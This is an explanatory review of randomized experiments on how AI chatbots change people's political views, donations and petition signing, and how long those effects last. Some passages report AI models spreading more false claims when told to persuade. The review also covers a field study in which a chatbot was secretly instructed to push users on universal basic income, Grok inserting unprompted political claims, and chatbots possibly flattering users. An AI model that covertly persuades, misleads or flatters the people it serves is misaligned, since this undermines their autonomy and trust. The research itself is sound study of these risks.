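Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its ethics committee's approval of the study, although the principal investigator had received a warning. The researchers then abandoned the study, according to The Decoder, so the questions about deleted posts and the human baseline may never be fully answered.

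### How a dividing line distorts the count

A delta reduces a change of any size to a yes or a no. Researchers do the same when they set a cutoff on a rating scale and count the people who cross it. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with covert persuasion by a chatbot, expressed its result in votes by counting support for a proposal as a vote in favour and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. On this measure, the persuasion moved 1 percent of votes in the intended direction relative to a control group, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The measure would count a shift from neutral to slightly in favour as a vote won, but would miss a shift from strong opposition to neutral.

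The number of people who cross the line depends on how many started near it. The same researchers also ran a conventional experiment with a single, open conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and everyone moves by exactly that much. The table shows how many people would cross, depending on where the line is.

| Position of the line | In favour before | In favour after | Gain per 100 people |
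|---|---|---|---|
| At the average attitude | 50% | 64% | 14 |
| 1 SD above the average | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| 2 SD above the average | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The persuasion is equally strong in every row. A much weaker shift of 0.1 standard deviations would win 4 people per 100 on an evenly divided question, more than the stronger shift wins in the bottom row. A campaigner can therefore get more conversions by choosing a question on which many people are lukewarm.

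Hackenburg and colleagues report conversion rates among initial opponents of 48 percent for AI and 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. These rates are counts of this kind, not effects. They also leave out everyone who started in favour, so they wouldn't fall if the arguments put some supporters off.

The AI's effect on opponents would be 48 percent minus the share who crossed after the neutral chat, but that share isn't in the paper's main text. A rough guess is possible from the other results. Every group of human persuaders moved average attitudes more than the neutral chat did, so the neutral chat probably converted fewer than 24 percent of opponents, which would put the AI's effect between 24 and 48 percentage points. The average effect was 4.7 points on the rating scale for the weakest human group, ordinary people recruited online, and 9.7 for the strongest, coached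 debaters. If these two groups also had the lowest and highest conversion rates, and conversion rises in a straight line with average effect, about 15 percent of opponents would cross with no persuasion at all. The AI would then have converted an extra 33 in every 100 opponents, but only the control group's own count could check those two assumptions.

The evidence for the AI's lead over humans is firmer, because participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI or a person. Among initial opponents, the AI's conversion rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the human persuaders' (confidence interval 12.9 to 20.1). On the rating scale, the AI's lead was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement, where three-quarters of participants agreed more than they did. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, but counting conversions across a cutoff makes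 the AI's advantage look about twice as large as it does on the rating scale.

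## What do randomized experiments find about how persuasive AI is?

Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups avoids most of the problems with conversions, deltas and remembered views. Most of the large AI persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 do this in much the same way. Participants rate a statement, software randomly assigns them to a persuasive chat or something else, and they rate the statement again. The researchers then compare the groups' final ratings, adjusting for the first ratings.

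The comparison usually takes the form of a regression:

final rating = a + b × first rating + E × chat

Here "chat" is 1 for people who had the persuasive chat and 0 for the others, so E is the estimated effect. Chance can leave one group slightly more favourable at the start. The term with b corrects for that and makes the estimate more precise. If first and final ratings correlate at r within each group, the first ratings account for r² of the variation in the final ones. With r = 0.8, 36 percent of the variation remains, so an experiment with 360 people gives about as precise an estimate as one with 1,000 that ignores the first ratings.

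### What the comparison group does

E is a difference, so its meaning depends on what the other group did.

| What the other group does | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Has no conversation, or watches an unrelated video | Everything the persuasive chat adds, including any effect of chatting with an AI at all |
| Chats with an AI about travel or another neutral topic | The effect of discussing the issue with the AI |
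| Records its own views on the issue aloud | What the AI adds to thinking about the issue alone |
| Reads a short persuasive message | What a conversation adds to a written argument |
| Talks with a human persuader | The AI's lead over people, but not whether either of them persuades |

Giving the control group a neutral chat matters most when the topic is AI itself. Half of the topics in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) concerned how chatbots should behave, and using a chatbot might itself change someone's views on that. The control group therefore chatted with the same models about travel.

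Having a control group record their own views addresses a different worry, that people might change their minds just by thinking about the question. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people to rate whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, while the control group only made a short recording of their opinions. The control group's first and final ratings correlated at 0.94, so thinking aloud changed little. Compared with that group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI held that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it held the opposite position. An AI with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model was told which position to hold but was never told to persuade anyone.

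Comparing AI with human persuaders can show which persuades better, but measuring how much either persuades also requires a group that nobody tries to persuade. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for money, either alone or while a persuader steered them towards an assigned answer. They chose that answer 67.5 percent of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and 59.9 percent of the time with a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. The 7.6-point gap is a fair measure of the AI's lead, but neither rate shows how much the persuader changed people's answers. When the assigned answer was correct, 88.6 percent chose it with Claude, but that includes everyone who already knew it. Estimating how many already knew it requires the results of the people who took the quiz alone.

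### 76,977 people and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. The three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people who chatted with the AI moved 9.4 points towards its position, on average across all the versions tested.

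They also randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions, to find out what makes an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, for models as their developers released them | 0.6 |
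| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

A second AI system predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade most. Using these predictions raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People without access to the largest models can therefore build a competitively persuasive system.

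Tailoring helped much less than public worries suggest. The *Science* version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports an effect of 8.5 points for chats without personal information, so tailoring increased that effect by about 5 percent. Conversation mattered more than tailoring. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved them 3.6 points more.

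Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive the best combination of these features could be. They used predictions from other parts of the data to pick the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, then measured their effect. Picking the combinations with the best results would have exaggerated their strength, because some would have done well by luck. Across the 500 conversations, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first.

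### More claims, and more false ones

The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tested, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. One AI system extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and another checked them against web sources. The two systems' results closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were more accurate than not.

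The AI was less accurate where it was more persuasive. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all conversations. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

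The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of heavier lying. Better evidence comes from models the researchers trained on successful conversations. Their share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points and they lost no persuasive power, so persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. They may conflict more when the position is false. In the experiments with conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting the theories by more than half.

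### Voters in three countries

Views on a policy may be easier to change than loyalty to a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's support for candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one or the other of the two leading candidates. People who heard opposite cases moved in opposite directions. Because the assignment was random, a change in opinion common to both groups can't explain that result.

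In the abstract of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues report that chats with AI changed preferences in the expected direction, by more than video advertisements typically do. In the paper's American experiment, Harris and Trump supporters moved between two and four points towards the candidate they opposed. Lin and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that such dialogues can change attitudes and voting intentions in countries with different electoral systems.

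The referees who reviewed an earlier version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* for *Nature* were less sure how much this mattered. In the published peer review file, one doubted that a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale could influence an election. Another wrote that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. One referee also objected that the work centred on the United States. The version under review covered only the presidential race and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the published paper added Canada and Poland.

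That earlier version also reported that the AI supporting Trump made more inaccurate statements than the one supporting Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025) argued in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the published results, that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what the models know. It can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", they wrote, as quoted by Nature Asia (2025).

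### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier studies, which had different participants and settings. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares advertisements and AI in the same experiment. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a human advocate for 30 to 60 seconds, or chat with one of four AI models. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The human advocate raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

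On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate of 9.7 points from their own earlier study, adjusted to 5.9 because the participants differed. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is larger than either figure, but how much larger depends on the adjustment. The chats also contained much more persuasive material than a short advertisement. In a typical chat, the participant read about 614 words from the chatbot and wrote 68.

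In November 2025 the team tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the AI would defend. The outcome was the share of people on the AI's side afterwards, minus the share in the group that saw the unrelated video. This is a conversion rate with the control group's conversions taken out, the figure that is missing from the 48 percent reported for AI in the 2026 experiments against human persuaders. (A neutral answer counted as opposition to the policy.)

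| Model | Extra people on the AI's side, per 100 | With a simple instruction to persuade | When told to rely on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These are conversions, so they can't be set beside the average shift of 9.4 points in the British experiments.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models persuade best and Grok worst. The evidence that Claude persuades better than Grok is good. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points, with a standard error of no more than about 2. Claude's lead over GPT-5 on the same issue was only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on the instructions. GPT-5 did slightly better than Claude when both were told only to persuade.

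The last two columns conflict with the British finding that information makes AI more persuasive. The same information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. When Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the conversations for ten persuasion strategies, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change, while urging people to take some concrete action had the strongest. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition to somebody who is already being persuaded. There is stronger evidence that the same instruction makes one model more persuasive and another less, because the prompts were randomly assigned. A result from one model and one prompt may therefore not hold for AI in general.

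### Chatbots against skilled people

Advertisements are a weak comparison for a chatbot because they can't respond to what people say. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who could respond and had strong reasons to do well. One group was the 87 best performers from a tournament among 1,154 members of the public. Another was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each at the researchers' expense, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

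| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill mattered, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary participants. But the highest estimate for any single person was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average.

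Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing.

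Slowing the AI down had a far larger effect. An elite debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters then fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

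With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear advantage for AI. They conclude that AI's lead comes from the volume of information it can deliver. The experiment supports this because the researchers assigned the limits at random. But the limits changed both the length and the speed of the messages, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Long, instant replies may also leave people less time to think of objections.

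The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed unable to notice the false claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the other side had lied or made things up.

### When nobody tells the AI to persuade

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that hasn't been told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues studied this situation by asking 4,088 Americans to explore a policy topic with one of six widely used models, none of which was instructed to persuade. The study's 65 policy proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens takes a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then retakes the survey. The researchers treat the opinion changes in these polls as a standard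 for healthy influence and measure whether chatbots move people in the same directions.

About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy said that the chat had changed their views. This is a count with no comparison group, and it relies on people's own account of the change. The researchers also report that ratings on the political questions moved by 0.94 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure ignores the direction of each change, so noise adds to it instead of cancelling out. If each of two ratings contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s, the average gap between them is

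2s / √π ≈ 1.13 s,

even if nobody's view changes. The invented study of drift had noise of about 11 points on a 100-point scale, or 1.1 on this one, which would produce an average gap of about 1.2 points with no persuasion at all.

The comparisons with the travel group are more informative. People who had discussed the policies changed their views significantly more than the travel group did. Their average shift on each proposal also tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, while the travel group showed no such pattern. That is encouraging, although a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ.

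Unlike deliberation in the polls, though, talking to a chatbot did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen would, but they didn't test this.

### Why earlier studies found no difference from humans

A review of earlier research, published in December 2025, the same month as the papers in *Science* and *Nature*, seemed to conflict with them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that had compared AI directly with humans. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations is half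 a point.

The review measured the AI's lead over people, so both could have changed opinions a lot even if they were equally persuasive. Its result does differ from the later finding that AI leads by several points, probably because the studies tested something else. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Of the 12 comparisons, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation. If both sides write one text of similar length, the AI can't use its speed or make more claims than a person could. We would then expect parity, since the AI in the 2026 experiments only tied with the debaters once it had to write at human length and speed.

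The Yale team's work suggests that better models are a second reason. Its earlier study, which supplied nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human persuasion. With newer models in a similar setting, the chatbots were more persuasive.

The meta-analysis only weakly supports these explanations. Results varied a lot between studies, but Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference by model or format when they examined each separately. When they examined model, format and subject together, conversations did better than single messages by about half a standard deviation. They warn that 12 results are too few for such an analysis and that it may have fitted noise. The early results also differed from one another, since the seven studies included the quiz experiment in which Claude beat paid humans.

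### Volunteers, text and strangers

Together, these experiments establish that a persuasive chat with an AI changes what people say they think, on average. The effect appears in several countries, and whether the comparison group had a neutral chat, watched an unrelated video or recorded their own thoughts. The two December 2025 papers share some authors, but the Yale and voice experiments come from separate teams. Random assignment rules out drift, and dropout was too low to account for the results. In the 2025 British experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, and the main findings held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind.

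Critics mostly ask whether the results apply to other people and settings. The participants were volunteers on paid survey sites, and a *Nature* referee pointed out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that most participants stayed longer than their payment required, and that in the 2026 experiments AI's lead over humans was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. This makes it unlikely that one unusual kind of participant produced the result. The experiments can't show how persuasive AI would be with people who would never agree to such a chat, because none of them took part.

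Lin and colleagues also told participants that an AI would try to persuade them, whereas the 2026 experiments didn't reveal whether the partner was human. Some of the AI's lead might therefore disappear if people knew what they were talking to, although one experiment with written messages suggests otherwise. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written policy messages moved people by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written moved people 1.0 point less than those labelled as human, with a confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Nearly everyone believed the label. But a label on a short message is a weaker reminder than a long conversation with a machine, so this result only partly answers the question.

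Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed text. The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues shows that AI can shift opinions in speech too, at least on one topic and with one model. It had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is still more persuasive than people in speech. It may not be, because a spoken conversation slows an AI to roughly human speed, and slowing it that much in text removed its lead. The typed comparison may also have favoured the AI slightly, because Hackenburg and colleagues stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, to keep out AI-written text, and didn't let them start typing until the other person had replied.

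The persuaders and the people they talked to were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not hold against a friend or doctor the person already trusts, and no experiment described here tests that. But much organised persuasion happens between strangers. Charity canvassers and campaign volunteers who text voters rarely know the people they approach, so the experiments closely match their situation.

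## Do measured effects last, and do they appear outside paid studies?

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings that people gave within minutes of a conversation researchers had paid them to have. For a campaign to gain votes this way, people have to have the conversation in the first place, the change has to last until they can vote, and they have to act on it. A large effect on an immediate rating doesn't guarantee any of these.

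### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone who had taken part in their experiments with AI and human persuaders. Of the people who had discussed a policy, 2,782 (about 69 percent) rated it again five to ten months after the conversation, with a median of ten months.

| | Effect right after the chat | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
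|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

The immediate effects differ slightly from those for the full sample because they cover only the people who came back. All the effects are differences from the group that had a neutral chat.

By the follow-up, AI's effect had mostly disappeared, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. AI retained 14 percent of its immediate effect and the human persuaders retained 5 percent, but the human figure is so uncertain that it could be as high as 25 percent. The comparison is evidence against one explanation of AI's success, that its long, instant messages leave people no time to think of objections. Attitudes that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, but AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders'.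 The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, though they analysed it with the same statistical models as the original experiments.

Two measurements can't show whether an effect fades steadily or drops quickly and then levels off. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured attitudes more often in a pilot for their field experiment on covert persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. Just afterwards, attitudes in the first group were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than in the second. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.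 Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the exact path is uncertain, but much of the loss seems to have come early.

Some changes last longer. Linch points out that the 20 percent reduction in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand was still there two months later. Perhaps people who have seen the evidence for a theory refuted have less reason to return to it than people who have heard one side of a policy debate. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of belief directly.

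### Giving money and signing petitions

Fading matters less when the person can act immediately. Someone who donates after a conversation has given the money, even if their opinion of the charity later changes.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers by 6.6 percent.

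The AI was therefore about three times as effective as the canvassers, though that ratio is imprecise. Only 341 people had the neutral chat, and the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points. The direct comparison is more precise, with the AI ahead of the canvassers by 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Part of the gap arose because the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI. Among those who gave, people who talked to the AI also gave more, by an average of 12.9 percent of the bonus.

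About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and made a new decision. This time the researchers detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers, and the difference between the two was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). A charity that wants a single gift could still use such a conversation, but one that depends on regular donors would learn little from the first result. Linch also doubts that decisions about fractions of a pound reveal much about larger donations.

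*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After a chat, participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website to do so. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked to sign. Compared with a neutral chat, AI persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

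The AI's effects on other actions in the first experiment were less consistent. People gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition, and they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave their donation with it when offered a chance to switch to another charity. They could also earn money for the organisation by clicking the screen up to 100 times. The AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was not significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

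### Agreement and action can come apart

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their effects on support for a petition and their effects on signing it. Among eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was close to statistically significant.

These correlations compare versions of the AI, so a person's views could still be related to what that person signs. The correlations are also weak evidence on their own, because with 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. Random error in each version's estimated effects would also make any real link look weaker.

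The results for individual strategies are more convincing, because the researchers assigned those at random. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardized units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But both increased signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies increased it the most, by 23.7 points.

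An exploratory analysis suggests why. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists call the second effect mobilization. It can produce signatures without changing anyone's mind, because the signers already agreed. Counting converted opponents would miss this effect, and counting signatures would make it look as if the AI had won people over.

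A test that measures only attitudes can therefore misrank persuasive AI systems for a campaign that wants people to act. But all eight strategies worked, and they were only 7.5 points apart on signing. If a campaign already has a reasonably good chatbot, the choice of technique may matter less than how many people the campaign can get to talk to it.

### Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to talk with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In ordinary use, people talk to chatbots about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, and a chatbot that brings up politics uninvited may make its attempt to persuade them obvious. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla wanted to know what a company could achieve with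 subtler attempts at persuasion.

They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and sent invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used. After they had spent about four weeks getting used to the new chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

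- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Supporters heard arguments against it and opponents heard arguments for it.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive chat about UBI, as in a conventional experiment.

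The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the person was already discussing a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects with everyday worries about work and money.

Participants in this study were still paid. They earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and they knew they might encounter persuasive material. But they chose what to talk about, and as a result only a third of the first group had encountered UBI after five weeks, though the researchers had expected almost everyone to. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot's home page for all three groups. Even so, 40 percent of the first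 group never encountered UBI, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations.

After eight weeks, the unannounced persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The result is statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction only. In a two-sided test, it would be borderline. It is therefore uncertain whether the persuasion had any effect, but the data rule out a large one.

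The single open chat shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion. When the researchers treated one of the questions as a ballot proposal, the open chat moved 21 percent of votes in the intended direction, and the hidden persuasion moved 1 percent. Both results come from the same pool of participants, so differences between people who join surveys and people who join field experiments can't explain the gap.

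### The people who never heard the argument

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people to whom the chatbot never mentioned UBI. Leaving them out would bring back selection bias, because people who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from those who ask about holidays.

The researchers instead estimated the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment. If the instructions changed opinions only by making the chatbot argue about UBI, people who never heard an argument contribute nothing to the average. The overall effect is then a diluted version of the effect on those who did:

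overall effect = share who heard an argument because of their assignment × effect on those people.

Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60 percent who met the topic, because the chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing the side it was supposed to. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives

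0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07,

or 0.068 before rounding, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.136. The calculation also assumes that the instructions didn't stop anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard, which seems safe here.

Rarity therefore explains only part of the difference between hidden and open persuasion. If it explained the whole difference, people who heard an argument would have moved by about 0.36 standard deviations, but they moved by less than a fifth of that.

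Fading may explain another part of the difference. The researchers measured the open chat's effect immediately, but people in the hidden persuasion group might have heard their last argument weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of those who answered that survey had written something in the previous 24 hours that gave the chatbot an opening to raise UBI. Among them, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14 standard deviations.

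| Persuasion | Who the estimate covers | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| One open chat | Everyone assigned to it, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | People who heard an argument and had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Everyone who heard an argument because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |

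The effect falls by half or more at each step. Roughly, the first drop reflects the weaker form of persuasion, the second reflects the time that had passed, and the third reflects the people the argument never reached. The 0.14 is the least certain figure, because it has a standard error of 0.05 and comes from people who happened to discuss a relevant subject at the right time.

The persuasion itself was understandably weak. In a typical conversation where the hidden persuader brought up UBI, the sentences naming UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat, and the person had usually asked about something else. Secrecy alone doesn't seem to explain the weakness, because the pilot on social media also used secret instructions and had a larger effect when people were paid to discuss the subject.

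More exposure didn't increase the effect either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of the effect building up. Repetition could in principle make up for fading, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing this in future experiments, but a few brief mentions over two months didn't.

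The open chat's effect may also fade with time. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden persuasion had so little effect, so nobody knows how much of the open chat's effect of 0.36 standard deviations lasted. If it faded as much as AI's effect did in the ten-month follow-up of the British experiments, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain.

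### Did users notice?

Participants in the hidden persuasion group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11). Velez and colleagues argue that pushing harder would make a company's chatbot more persuasive but would also drive away users.

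Participants' behavior supports this argument less than their statements do. The hidden persuasion group sent about as many messages as the others during the eight weeks. They may have stayed because they were paid, so the experiment can't show whether real customers would have left. Real customers might also find it hard to leave a service that holds years of their conversations.

Outside auditors could also catch such a company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions. Hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so the auditors could notice when those answers begin to lean to one side. A company that pushed a general political outlook instead of one policy would have more chances to persuade users, but it would also leave more evidence.

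### If AI is so persuasive, where are the results?

Tadepalli argues that a technology this persuasive, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have had visible effects by now. He finds none in the 2026 US midterm elections. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7 percent of those targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

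The texting figures are the most useful part of this evidence, because they show how reach limits persuasion. Suppose everyone who replied had moved as much as people did in the open chat about UBI, which is optimistic for an election. The campaign would have gained

0.017 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0036,

or between three and four votes for every 1,000 people it texted.

The election results are much weaker evidence because, as with a before-and-after count, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Without the advertisements, Republicans might have lost by more, and a half-point gain would be impossible to detect beside a four-point polling error with many possible causes. AI-generated advertisements also differ from the conversations in the experiments, since they can be cheap to produce but otherwise ordinary advertisements.

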